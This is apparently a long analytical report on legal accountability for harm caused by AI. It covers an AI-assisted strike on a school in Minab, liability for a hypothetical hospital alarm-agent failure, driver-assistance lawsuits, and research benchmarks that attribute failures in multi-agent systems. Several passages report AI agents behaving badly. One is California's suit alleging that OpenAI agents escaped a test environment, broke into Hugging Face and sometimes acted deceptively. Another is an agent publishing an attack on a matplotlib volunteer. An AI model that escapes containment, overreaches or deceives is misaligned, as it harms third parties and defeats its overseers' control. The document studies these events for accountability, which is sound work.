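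The bigger obstacle is that Article 28 requires a subordinate to have committed a crime. If every subordinate honestly believed that the building was military, none of them committed a war crime under Article 30, and the commander had no crime to prevent. Maven can't be the guilty subordinate, as Alessandra Spadaro pointed out in the title of a 2023 article, *A Weapon is No Subordinate*. A commander who personally approved the strike would be judged on their own intent and knowledge, so the problem of honest mistakes would arise again.

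US military law offers a more realistic charge. Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice makes it an offence to neglect a duty that the accused knew about or should have known about. Just Security favours this charge because a prosecutor would not have to prove that anyone intended to hit a school. An officer who was responsible for confirming the target's current status and didn't do so could face a court-martial.

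But Article 92 applies only to people in uniform, so it would not cover a civilian intelligence analyst who should have updated the entry, or a civilian defence secretary who cut the staff responsible for such checks. The prosecutor would also have to prove that the failure breached a particular person's duty. US doctrine requires confirmation of a target's current status, but Just Security notes that targeting officers, lawyers and the commander share that responsibility, so each could say that they relied on the others. An analyst who recorded the change in a tool that nobody had connected to the target database may have shown poor judgement without breaking a specific rule. Dereliction is also harder to prove when an organisation never makes anybody responsible for keeping an entry current.

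Even a conviction for dereliction might seem inadequate, since the offence is a failure to perform a duty and barely reflects the 150 or more deaths. Kumar notes that the US military code contains no specific war crimes, so prosecutors have to use ordinary offences such as murder, which fit a targeting mistake badly. After US forces repeatedly struck a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, the military found that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. It decided that these violations were not war crimes, because it reserved the term for intentional acts, and it imposed minimal discipline.

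### The contractors

Palantir and Anthropic supplied software to the campaign, but the International Criminal Court cannot try a company. It could in principle try individual employees if it has jurisdiction. They would have a strong defence, because the court can generally convict someone of assisting a crime only if they acted for the purpose of facilitating it, and nobody has suggested that any engineer wanted Maven to hit a school.

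A lawsuit against a military supplier in the United States would face the government-contractor defence, which shields suppliers from paying for design choices that the military made. The Supreme Court set out the conditions for this defence in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case in which a dead pilot's father claimed that a helicopter's escape hatch was defective. A supplier is protected from claims about its design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of dangers that the supplier knew about and the government didn't.

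In Maven's case, the defence would depend on who decided how the system handles old records. Palantir has a good argument if the Pentagon specified that Maven should display targets without a date warning, but a weaker one if Palantir designed that screen itself and the Pentagon merely bought the product. Because the database belongs to the Defense Intelligence Agency, Palantir could also argue that its software handled a false entry as it was supposed to. The families would have to reply that competent targeting software should catch such entries, and they would need military records to prove it.

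Contractors have also argued that federal law blocks claims arising from combat. In 2009, a federal appeals court accepted a version of this argument in suits over abuse at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. The argument is more disputed when a contractor has broken the military's instructions. In practice, a contractor might have to pay only if it hid a known fault or departed from what the military had approved, and neither is evident at Minab.

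### The duty to investigate

States must investigate credible allegations that their forces committed war crimes and, where appropriate, prosecute the suspects. The Pentagon's rules also require an inquiry into possible violations of the laws of war. The duty to investigate applies before anyone has proved a violation, so claiming an honest mistake does not remove it. Just Security considers the facts at Minab more than sufficient to trigger this duty.

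In *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, Boothby (2026) says a proper inquiry should establish who was in the school and whether any information suggests that any of them were not civilians. It should also use mission records and video to identify the exact munition and its effects, and consider all relevant information, classified or not. For an attack shaped by AI, that information would have to include the system's settings and what it displayed to staff. Bo warns that opaque models could make such an inquiry much harder. Many of the useful questions about Minab, though, concern dates and settings, and investigators can answer them from good logs without explaining how a neural network works.

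The military's current administrative inquiry may meet only part of the duty because, as Kumar points out, it does not by itself provide reparation or a prosecution. Past US inquiries into strikes, from the Belgrade embassy in 1999 to Baghuz, Syria, in 2019, focused on the rules of engagement and did not investigate the strikes as possible war crimes. If the Minab inquiry does the same, even a full and honest report could leave open whether anyone acted recklessly.

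Just Security goes further, claiming a legal consensus that a responsible state cannot adequately investigate itself when so many civilians have died. That is legally doubtful, because customary law places the duty to investigate on the state whose forces are accused. The better argument is that the investigators must be independent of everyone whose conduct is in question. The UN mission has asked all parties to ensure independent investigations and hold those responsible to account, and it has urged the United States to compensate the victims fully (Global Issues, *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians*, 2026).

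### Is the gap larger than it was with human soldiers?

None of the legal gaps described so far depends on AI. If officers had picked the school from a printed list, Article 30 would still excuse an honest mistake. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller similarly argues that a soldier commits no war crime by destroying a civilian vehicle in the genuine belief that it is an enemy tank, or by firing a normally reliable missile that malfunctions. He therefore thinks an accountability gap created by autonomous weapons matters only if it is "larger than the ones that currently exist when states use only human soldiers". He expects machines to misidentify fewer targets than soldiers do because machines are free of fear, anger and human cognitive bias.

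In *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Bo (2025) rejects comparing human and machine error. Militaries mostly combine people and AI, so errors are rarely purely human or purely machine. People choose the data and assumptions behind a target list, and the list then shapes what other people notice. Militaries also publish too little about human mistakes to provide a baseline, and accuracy measured on test data may not hold in a new war. Bo adds that the existing accountability gap does not justify another. It persists partly because criminal law concentrates on intended harm and governments lack the will to deal with unintended harm.

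Heller's test is a sensible way to decide whether a military should adopt a system. If Maven prevented more wrongful strikes than it caused, banning it to keep responsibility clear would lead to more deaths. But the test should consider the total number of strikes as well as the error rate. If AI halves the share of strikes that go wrong but lets a military carry out three times as many, the number of wrongful strikes rises by half, and so may the number of deaths for which nobody answers.

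Bo is right that nobody can make this comparison properly today, but that is mainly because of missing records, which a military could start to keep. Her other objection does not depend on such data. Even if AI leaves the gap as large as before, the families at Minab have just as much reason to want someone held responsible.

Bo expects criminal law to focus less on people who intend an attack and more on people who fail to supervise one, with courts asking which risks they could have foreseen. That would cover more of the conduct at Minab. It could also turn those supervisors into "moral crumple zones", people blamed for failures they had little control over, a danger Bo recognises from aviation accidents. A court could reduce that danger by first asking who decided how much time and information the supervisor would get.

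### What would the proposed remedies change?

The most popular proposal is to require meaningful human control. In the philosophical version, at least one person must understand the system and know that they may have to answer for it. A legal rule that required only human approval would have changed nothing at Minab, where a person almost certainly approved the target. Bo cites a report on Lavender, an Israeli system that marked people as possible targets, in which a source described spending about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a bombing. A useful rule would have to specify what the person approving a target must be able to see and check, starting with the age of the target record.

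Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, would not have applied either, because Maven leaves the attack to people. The directive is also internal policy, so the Pentagon can change it and victims cannot sue under it. The department's January 2026 AI strategy promotes faster adoption and calls for contracts that allow "any lawful use" of the AI the department buys. That leaves the law of war as the main outside limit on how the military uses these systems. This is worrying because much careless conduct falls short of a crime.

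Weapons reviews could catch some faults earlier. Additional Protocol I requires its parties, under Article 36, to check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law. The US isn't a party but has its own review policy. Lawyers disagree about whether decision-support software is covered. If it is, reviewers could refuse to approve a system that hides the age of its data. But a review before deployment would not have corrected the entry for one school, and states would have to repeat the review whenever the software or its data sources changed substantially.

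Rebecca Crootof's *War Torts* (2022) proposes that states pay for civilian harm in war whether or not the act that caused it was lawful. The families would not have to prove recklessness or work out what the AI did, and militaries would have a financial reason to keep their target databases up to date. This would help most when civilians die despite every reasonable precaution, since nobody now owes their families anything. The United States probably already owes reparation for Minab, but the families have no body that can order it to pay. War torts would solve that only if states agreed to create such a body and obey it. Payment without fault would also not establish who had ignored the warnings.

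States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The current group of experts had a mandate to develop elements of a possible agreement by consensus and report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. Because the group works by consensus, a single state can block a text that almost all the others support. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a General Assembly resolution on these weapons and three voted against, including Russia, which also takes part in the consensus talks.

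The group's 2025 draft text covered weapons that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention, and called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". A treaty like this might prevent the kind of robot attack that Sparrow imagined, but it would not cover a system like Maven unless the negotiators extended it to decision-support software.

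## Who pays or is punished when AI agents cause harm outside war?

In civil law, carelessness is often enough to make someone pay, though it is seldom a war crime. Victims outside war also have courts that can order payment, unlike the families at Minab. But victims outside war must still show which of several organisations was careless, or rely on a rule that does not require carelessness.

Suppose a hospital uses three AI agents to reduce false alarms from its bedside oxygen monitors. The first agent lengthens the delay before an alarm sounds. The second makes the monitor wait for more low readings in a row. The third sends the alarm to a nurse's phone instead of a loudspeaker on the ward. Each change stays within the hospital's limits and passes its own automated test. A technician approves all three, but nobody tests them together. That night an alarm reaches the nurse four minutes late,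 and a patient dies.

The family might sue the developer that trained the model, the vendor that built the agents on top of it, the hospital that deployed them, or the technician who operated them.

| Body of law | What the family must prove | Who is most likely to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Someone failed to take reasonable care and so caused a foreseeable kind of harm | The hospital, perhaps the vendor |
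| Product liability | A product was defective and the defect caused the death | The vendor, perhaps the developer |
| Agency | An employee committed a wrong in the course of the job | The hospital, for the technician's mistakes |

### Negligence

The family's best negligence claim is against the hospital, which owed the patient a duty of care and let a safety system change without then testing how long an alarm took. The family must show that this kind of failure could foreseeably hurt a patient, but not that anyone foresaw this combination of settings. The vendor may also be liable if it knew the agents would work together and tested them only one at a time.

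The developer sold a general-purpose model and had no say over the alarms, so the family would need evidence that the developer knew of a relevant weakness, such as agents checking less when they work in teams, and gave no warning. The technician also has a good defence, because the screen showed three passes and a court would ask what a reasonable technician would have done with the same screen and the same time.

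Causation can be hard to establish when several changes combine. Suppose any two of the three changes would have delayed the alarm long enough to kill the patient. Undoing one would not have saved her, so under the usual "but for" test no single change caused her death. The assessors' 3 to 0 vote for a strike had the same structure. Many American courts would still count each change as a cause, under a rule that grew out of cases in which separate fires merged and destroyed a property. This hardly matters if one hospital is answerable for all three changes, but it could matter a great deal if three vendors each supplied one agent.

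### Product liability

Product liability depends on the product rather than its makers' conduct. In many US states, a family alleging a defective design must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. That should be easy here, because the vendor could have added a final step that simulates a low reading and times the alarm. The hospital usually isn't liable on this claim, because it provides a service and does not sell the agents.

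American courts have often hesitated to call software a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against Character Technologies, a chatbot company, over a teenager's suicide, to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. Lawyers now tend to plead both strict product liability and negligence. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of another teenager who died claim defective design and failure to warn under both theories. They also sued OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as did Florida in a case described in PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. The AI LEAD Act, a bill in the U.S. Senate, would treat AI systems as products.

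The vendor could blame the developer's model, and the developer could reply that the vendor had changed it. A template product liability bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, defines a "substantial alteration" narrowly. To qualify, someone else's change must alter the model's behaviour or risks in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen, and it must be the proximate cause of the harm. Adapting a general-purpose model to manage hospital software would probably not qualify, because developers expect customers to make such adaptations.

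### The law of agency

In law, an agent is a person who acts on someone else's behalf, and an employer pays for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work. The *Restatement of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, says that a computer program cannot be an agent in this sense and treats programs as tools of the people who use them.

Claimants can win even when a company disowns its software. In 2024 Air Canada argued before a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, after the chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay. A vendor may also be liable under agency law. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California let a discrimination claim proceed in 2024 on the theory that Workday, whose software screens job applicants, was an agent of the employers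 that used it.

But treating AI agents as tools can also leave victims worse off, because replacing an employee with an AI agent removes one of their easiest claims. If a nurse had carelessly set the alarm delay, the hospital would have to pay even if it had trained and supervised her perfectly. When software makes the same mistake, the family has to prove that the hospital was careless or that the product was defective.

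Courts or legislatures could close this gap by making organisations pay for an AI agent's mistakes as they do for an employee's. That would work well for a single bad act, but less well in the alarm case, where each agent stayed within its limits and it is hard to say which one did anything wrong. The family would do better to argue that the hospital organised the work negligently.

### The driver was prosecuted and Uber was not

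In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber quickly settled with members of her family, so no jury decided how to divide civil liability for her death. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging the company criminally. Another prosecutor's office later charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

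Federal crash investigators found that Vasquez had been looking at her phone. They also found that Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while the computer was driving, and had cut the crew from two people to one. Uber's software did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Vasquez could have prevented the death by watching the road, so she was not simply a moral crumple zone, but Uber's choices had left her as almost the only safeguard.

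American law generally holds a company guilty of a crime through the acts of its employees, and it is hard to find a guilty employee when many people each contributed a little. In Britain, a 2007 law lets courts convict an organisation of corporate manslaughter without finding any one manager personally guilty. The organisation must have grossly breached a duty of care, and the way its senior managers ran its activities must have been a substantial part of the breach. Such a law could apply to a hospital whose managers had been warned repeatedly about untested alarms, but probably not to one that made a single careless mistake.

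### How a jury divided the blame in the Tesla case

A civil jury can split responsibility in a way a criminal court can't. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, switched on. He bent down to look for his phone, and the car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

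Tesla blamed McGee, whose foot was on the accelerator. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had exaggerated what Autopilot could do. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible. The jury valued the losses at about $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

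No formula produced the 33%, so the result is rough, but it lets a court hold the maker responsible without excusing the driver.

The verdict may be overturned or reduced on appeal. In July 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw it out, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory award. According to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), a Chinese report based on coverage by the car site Electrek, they argued that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation and that the trial court ignored a cap in Florida law. The proposed limit would reduce Tesla's total bill from about $243 million to $172 million. A Florida senator also proposed a law to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems, but it stalled in committee in March.

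The car's data also mattered in another case. After a Tesla hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman, her family sued the company and the driver, who blamed Autopilot, according to Stan (2026), *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*. The National Transportation Safety Board then found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. This seriously weakens the driver's account, but it does not settle whether the car's design made such a mistake more likely. Many cases end before a verdict. Tesla settled another lawsuit in September, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026). Settlements get money to families sooner but give later courts no ruling to follow.

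### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July intrusion in which its agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on public nuisance law and the state's Unfair Competition Law. A public nuisance is, broadly, a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the community shares. California says OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about how safely it tested its models. The state wants a court order to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of profits, and fines of $2,500 per violation, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*.

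Foreseeability is central to California's case. The state needs to tie the danger to choices OpenAI made, but it would not have to show that OpenAI expected an attack on Hugging Face in particular. In its complaint, California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI knew its models could find new security flaws and sometimes acted deceptively. The state also alleges that OpenAI left out or removed safeguards while experimenting with the models, that its test environment had flaws the agents could exploit, and that in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that agents had already got out.

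OpenAI would have a weak defence to a charge of carelessness if it argued that the agents went beyond their instructions. KQED explains that the company had told the models to hack, but not to leave the test environment or break into another company's servers. But a company that tells software to break into computers should expect it to break into the wrong ones when containment fails.

OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But the complaint also says that OpenAI and others discovered similar attacks after the one on Hugging Face. An incident that nobody had noticed by July is good evidence of poor monitoring, but it doesn't prove what OpenAI knew then. The dates on which staff learned of each incident would therefore be more useful to the state than the total.

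OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company also said it had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. The first point could weaken its defense, because a problem that every lab has identified is easier to foresee. A company also isn't excused because its competitors are equally careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying radios that would have warned of a storm, even though few tugs carried them.

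OpenAI has a better argument about what counts as a public nuisance. Because the agents broke into particular organisations' computers, a court may doubt that they interfered with a right shared by the whole public. California replies in effect that anything connected to the internet is at risk from the next escape. The claim about misleading statements avoids this problem, because the state mainly has to show that OpenAI's assurances were likely to deceive people.

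The total fine would depend on what a court counts as a violation. It would be $200,000 if each of 80 losses of control counted once, but $2.5 billion if a misleading statement to each of a million users counted separately. The fines would not compensate Hugging Face, which would have to bring its own claim.

A criminal case would be harder. The main federal hacking law punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation, and there is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI meant the agents to enter Hugging Face. Bonta nevertheless told reporters, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). Civil law mostly doesn't allow that either, because it has no way to make a machine pay.

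### Europe makes defects easier to prove

The complaint accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted documents. A claimant with fewer resources than California would probably get even less. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive is meant to make it easier for claimants to get evidence from companies. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date.

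The directive treats software as a product, including AI that customers use over the internet. It exempts free and open-source software that people develop outside a commercial activity. Claimants must still prove a defect, damage and a link between the two, but they get help with each step:

- **Disclosure:** once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
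- **Presumed defect:** the court must presume that the product was defective if the company fails to disclose that evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
- **Presumed causation:** once the defect is established, the court must presume that it caused the harm if the harm is typical of that defect.
- **Complex cases:** if proof is still excessively difficult for technical reasons, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

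The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

If the hospital were in France, the family could use these rules to get the vendor's logs and test results, and would not need to explain how the model chose the longer delay. The vendor could still escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless the country has removed that defence. This defence is the closest the directive comes to Matthias's gap, and it would not help a vendor that could have found the problem by timing one alarm.

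The directive allows only individuals to claim, and it covers death, injury, and damage to private property or data, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not use it. It also does little to make the hospital liable, because the hospital did not make the product. The family would have to sue the hospital under ordinary national law and prove fault.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help with claims like that. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Critics had argued that the directive would overlap with the new product rules and the EU's AI Act. That objection is fair for the disclosure rules for vendors, but the withdrawal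 leaves victims of a careless deployer with whatever help their own country's law provides.

### Should developers pay when nobody was careless?

Strict liability makes someone pay for harm without proof of carelessness. American courts already apply it to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute would add the development and release of frontier AI models to the list and make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, even if the model had acted autonomously or unexpectedly. According to the institute's summary, the bill would also void contracts that force others to cover a frontier developer's losses, so a developer could not use small print to pass the cost to a hospital. One patient's family would probably still need the ordinary claims, which the bill preserves.

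LawAI, a legal research organisation, argues in a commentary that strict liability makes developers ask what would make a system safe rather than what the rules require. It considers the danger to innovation the best objection, but replies that developers would only be paying for the harm they cause. That reply is incomplete because much of the benefit of a good medical AI system goes to patients and hospitals. A developer that pays for all the harm but earns only part of the benefit might withhold a system that saves lives on balance. The innovation objection is weaker for reckless internal testing, where outsiders bear much of the risk and receive little in return.

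Two federal proposals address harm to third parties. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents harm them (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). The SAFE AI Act is still an outline, which its sponsors published in November. It includes civil penalties, an emergency power to stop dangerous models, and minimum federal standards that states could exceed (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) adds that the draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

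That rule suits the Hugging Face case, since the company had no part in the test and nobody told the agents to attack it. It is harder to apply to the hospital case, where nobody intended the four-minute delay, but the developer did not set the limits or skip the final test. If the developer must pay regardless, the hospital has less reason to check its alarms. The final text could avoid this by letting developers recover part of the payment from careless deployers.

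The RISE Act would protect AI developers from some lawsuits if they publish details of how their models work and fail. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* says developers would lose this protection if they acted recklessly or failed to update the documents within 30 days of a new version or a newly discovered flaw. Doctors and lawyers would remain liable for how they use AI. The published documents would help hospitals choose safer systems, but a doctor could have to pay for a flaw that only the developer could fix.

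Liability of any kind is worth little if the defendant cannot pay. Compulsory insurance would help, and insurers could demand safety tests before offering cover. The United States has required nuclear operators to carry insurance since 1957. If an accident costs more than the operator's policy covers, the other operators contribute to a shared pool, which gives them some reason to care about one another's safety. But Congress also capped the industry's liability, so victims or taxpayers could bear the cost of the worst accidents. A similar cap for AI would protect victims least in the catastrophes that strict liability is meant to deter.

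Insurers also lack the long record of losses they need to set sensible premiums. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. If a government made insurance compulsory too soon, insurers might refuse to sell it, or might charge such uniform premiums that a hospital could not lower its own by testing its alarms. Better records of failures would make insurance easier to price. They would also help an insurer that had paid the patient's family decide whether it could recover the money from the vendor.

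## How can investigators find which agent and which step caused a failure?

To recover money from the vendor, the hospital's insurer has to show which of the three agents, if any, caused the late alarm, and who authorised that agent to change the settings. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, treats these as separate problems. Causal attribution means finding the agent whose action produced the outcome, and principal attribution means finding the person or organisation on whose authority the agent acted, known as its principal. An investigator can solve one without the other. When an OpenClaw agent published its attack on the matplotlib volunteer, everyone knew which agent had done it, but for over a week nobody could find out who was running it.

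Causal attribution can fail in three ways. The record may be incomplete because each agent holds only part of the history and nobody kept the messages between them. The record may be complete but too long and tangled for investigators to identify the decisive step. Or there may be no decisive step because the harm came from several actions that were each reasonable, as in the hospital case if each change to the alarm was harmless alone. Reid and colleagues say that when no step was decisive, investigators can only attribute the harm to the participating agents together. They think better record-keeping would solve the other two problems. They are right about incomplete records, but experiments suggest that the decisive step is still hard to find when the record is complete.

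### Would a different action have changed the outcome?

Most methods begin with a counterfactual test of whether the failure would still have happened if an agent had acted differently. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to AI agents. The investigator takes a failed run, replaces one mistaken action with a correct one, leaves everything before it unchanged, and works out what would have followed. If the run would have succeeded, the mistake was a "decisive error". If a run contains several decisive errors, Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest.

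This test identifies no cause in a unanimous vote like the three assessors', because changing any one vote would not change the outcome. In 2004, the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a graded measure in which a party's degree of responsibility is 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before that party's own choice decides the outcome. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) builds this measure into an auditing system.

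If eleven people vote 11 to 0 for a strike, five supporters would have to switch sides, making the result 6 to 5, before any remaining supporter could reverse it alone. The number of switches needed, k, is 5, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/(k+1), or 1/6. If the vote was 6 to 5 to begin with, k is 0 and each of the six majority voters has a degree of 1. The degrees need not add up to 1 because they are not shares of a total.

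By the same calculation, each of the three assessors has a degree of 1/2 after their 3 to 0 vote. Each of the three changes in the hospital also has a degree of 1/2 if any two of them would have delayed the alarm for too long, because undoing one change would make each of the other two decisive.

People can still dilute their responsibility by joining a larger majority. In a unanimous vote of 101 people, each voter's degree of responsibility is only 1/51. The measure also ignores whether a choice was careless. Chockler and Halpern's separate measure, the degree of blame, accounts for what a party believed at the time.

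### Three agents and an old photograph

Suppose that three agents replace the single one in the warehouse case, and that the archive does contain a recent image. The log reads as follows:

| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Asked for a clear image of the building |
| 2 | Retriever | Found nine images and sent the sharpest, which was seven weeks old |
| 3 | Checker | Confirmed that the image showed the right building, and approved it |

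A blurrier image, taken two days before the strike, shows families living in the warehouse. If the planner had asked for the newest image, the retriever would have sent that one and the warehouse would not have reached the target list. The warehouse would also have stayed off the list if the retriever had preferred recent images to sharp ones. The planner and the retriever therefore each have a degree of 1.

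The checker's degree depends on what we imagine it doing instead. If it had rejected the image for being too old, the retriever would have sent a newer one, so the checker's degree is also 1. But perhaps it could only accept or reject an image, without giving a reason. After a rejection, the retriever would have sent the next sharpest image, which was also weeks old, and the strike would have gone ahead. Rejecting the image would have prevented the strike only if the retriever had also behaved differently, so k is 1 and the checker's degree is 1/2. If the checker was instructed only to confirm the location, it made no mistake, and the investigator should look at whoever wrote the instructions.

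To name a single culprit, investigators must also choose which mistake to blame. Zhang and colleagues' rule points to the planner if its vague request counts as a mistake, because that request came first. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, would pick the checker if its job included checking dates, because the system could still have recovered until the checker missed the problem. The labels in *AgentRx* (2026), a collection of 170 failed runs, similarly mark the first failure from which the agents could not recover.

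But in the warehouse case, people look at the list after the checker does. If investigators applied the recoverability rule to those people too, they would pick the analyst or the commander, as the last person who could have caught the error, rather than any of the three agents. This is a reasonable way to find where a safeguard failed, but using it to assign blame would reliably produce moral crumple zones.

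### The first experiments

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a language model could identify the agent and step responsible for a failure. Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels. The researchers then had OpenAI's GPT-4o examine the logs in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly choosing which half of the remaining log contained the error.

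The model was best at finding the responsible agent when it read the whole log at once, with 53.5% accuracy, compared with about 21% for random guessing. Reading one step at a time worked best for finding the step where the failure began, but accuracy was only 14.2%, barely above the roughly 12% expected from guessing. In the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods found almost none of the decisive steps.

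The methods were more useful when their results were combined over many failures. Across the failures of one hand-built system, all three correctly identified the agent that most often made the decisive error. A company could use that result to decide which agent to repair first, but the patient's family could not use it to learn which agent failed on a particular night.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examined kinds of failure rather than where failures start. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), Cemri and colleagues sorted failures from more than 1,600 runs into 14 types and found that poor coordination and poor system design did as much harm as individual models' errors. Reid and colleagues cite an estimate that about a third of multi-agent failures involve miscoordination, such as agents withholding information or not asking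 for clarification. A search for one faulty agent can therefore miss the main problem, and if the design was bad, the people most at fault may not appear in the log.

### What improved in 2026

Scores were low in 2025 partly because Who&When records what agents said but not the instructions and context they received. Chen and colleagues judged that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of its failures from that information. They built TraceElephant, a collection of 220 failures from three systems. It contains each agent's inputs, outputs and exchanges with tools, along with each system's design and a working copy that investigators can rerun.

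An AI agent then searched for the error using the full records and the correct answer to each task. It identified the responsible agent in 65.9% of cases and the decisive step in 30.3%. Without the inputs and the description of the system, those figures fell to about 54% and 17%. Letting it rerun the system from the steps it suspected raised its step accuracy only to 33.3%. Full records helped much more than reruns did, but the searching agent still missed the decisive step in about two cases out of three.

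*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) improves how a model reads the log. The model first maps which steps used the results of earlier ones, then marks suspicious steps, traces where each error came from and how it spread, and chooses the decisive error. In one run, an agent retrieved a correct table of film rankings at step 12, another agent overlooked a film in it at step 16, and the team gave the wrong total at step 19. DeFA correctly chose step 16.

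On the Who&When benchmark, DeFA found the right agent in 72.3% of runs and the exact step in 52.7%, beating the seven other methods Deng and colleagues tried. A method that reads one step at a time, using the same 2026 model, found the exact step in 27.2% of runs. So DeFA seems to account for more of the progress since 2025 than the newer model does.

Long logs also take a lot of computation for a model to read. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) starts from the final result and works backwards through the handoffs between agents, so that the model reads only the connected steps in detail. The main tests included 1,140 runs that averaged 156 steps. In each test, CoLFA was slightly more accurate than its best rival and processed 66% to 90% less text.

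### High scores on planted errors

The highest scores come from failures that researchers caused on purpose. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a collection of 12,326 failed runs. Its creators injected an error at one step of each successful run and kept only the runs that failed as a result. They therefore knew which step caused each failure without asking experts.

In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a simple program to rank the steps of a run by the words and word fragments in them. It found the exact step that caused the failure in 91% of the text runs in Who&When Pro. When they retrained and tested it on failures that agents had produced on their own, it found the exact step in 27% of cases.

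| Method | Failures tested | Source of the errors | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one step at a time (2025) | 184, Who&When | Agents' own | 14% |
| AI agent searching full records | 220, TraceElephant | Agents' own | 30% |
| DeFA | 184, Who&When | Agents' own | 53% |
| DeFA | 300, Who&When Pro | Injected | 80% |
| RecordRoute | 218, TraceElephant | Agents' own | 27% |
| RecordRoute | 6,257, Who&When Pro | Injected | 91% |

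The tests differ in length and difficulty, and RecordRoute had far fewer natural failures to learn from. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found another reason for the difference: injected errors can leave marks unrelated to the mistake. In 310 of 311 runs of one text-game agent, the agent's written reasoning stopped immediately after the injected error. A rule that picked the last step with any reasoning, regardless of its content, was right 99.7% of the time.

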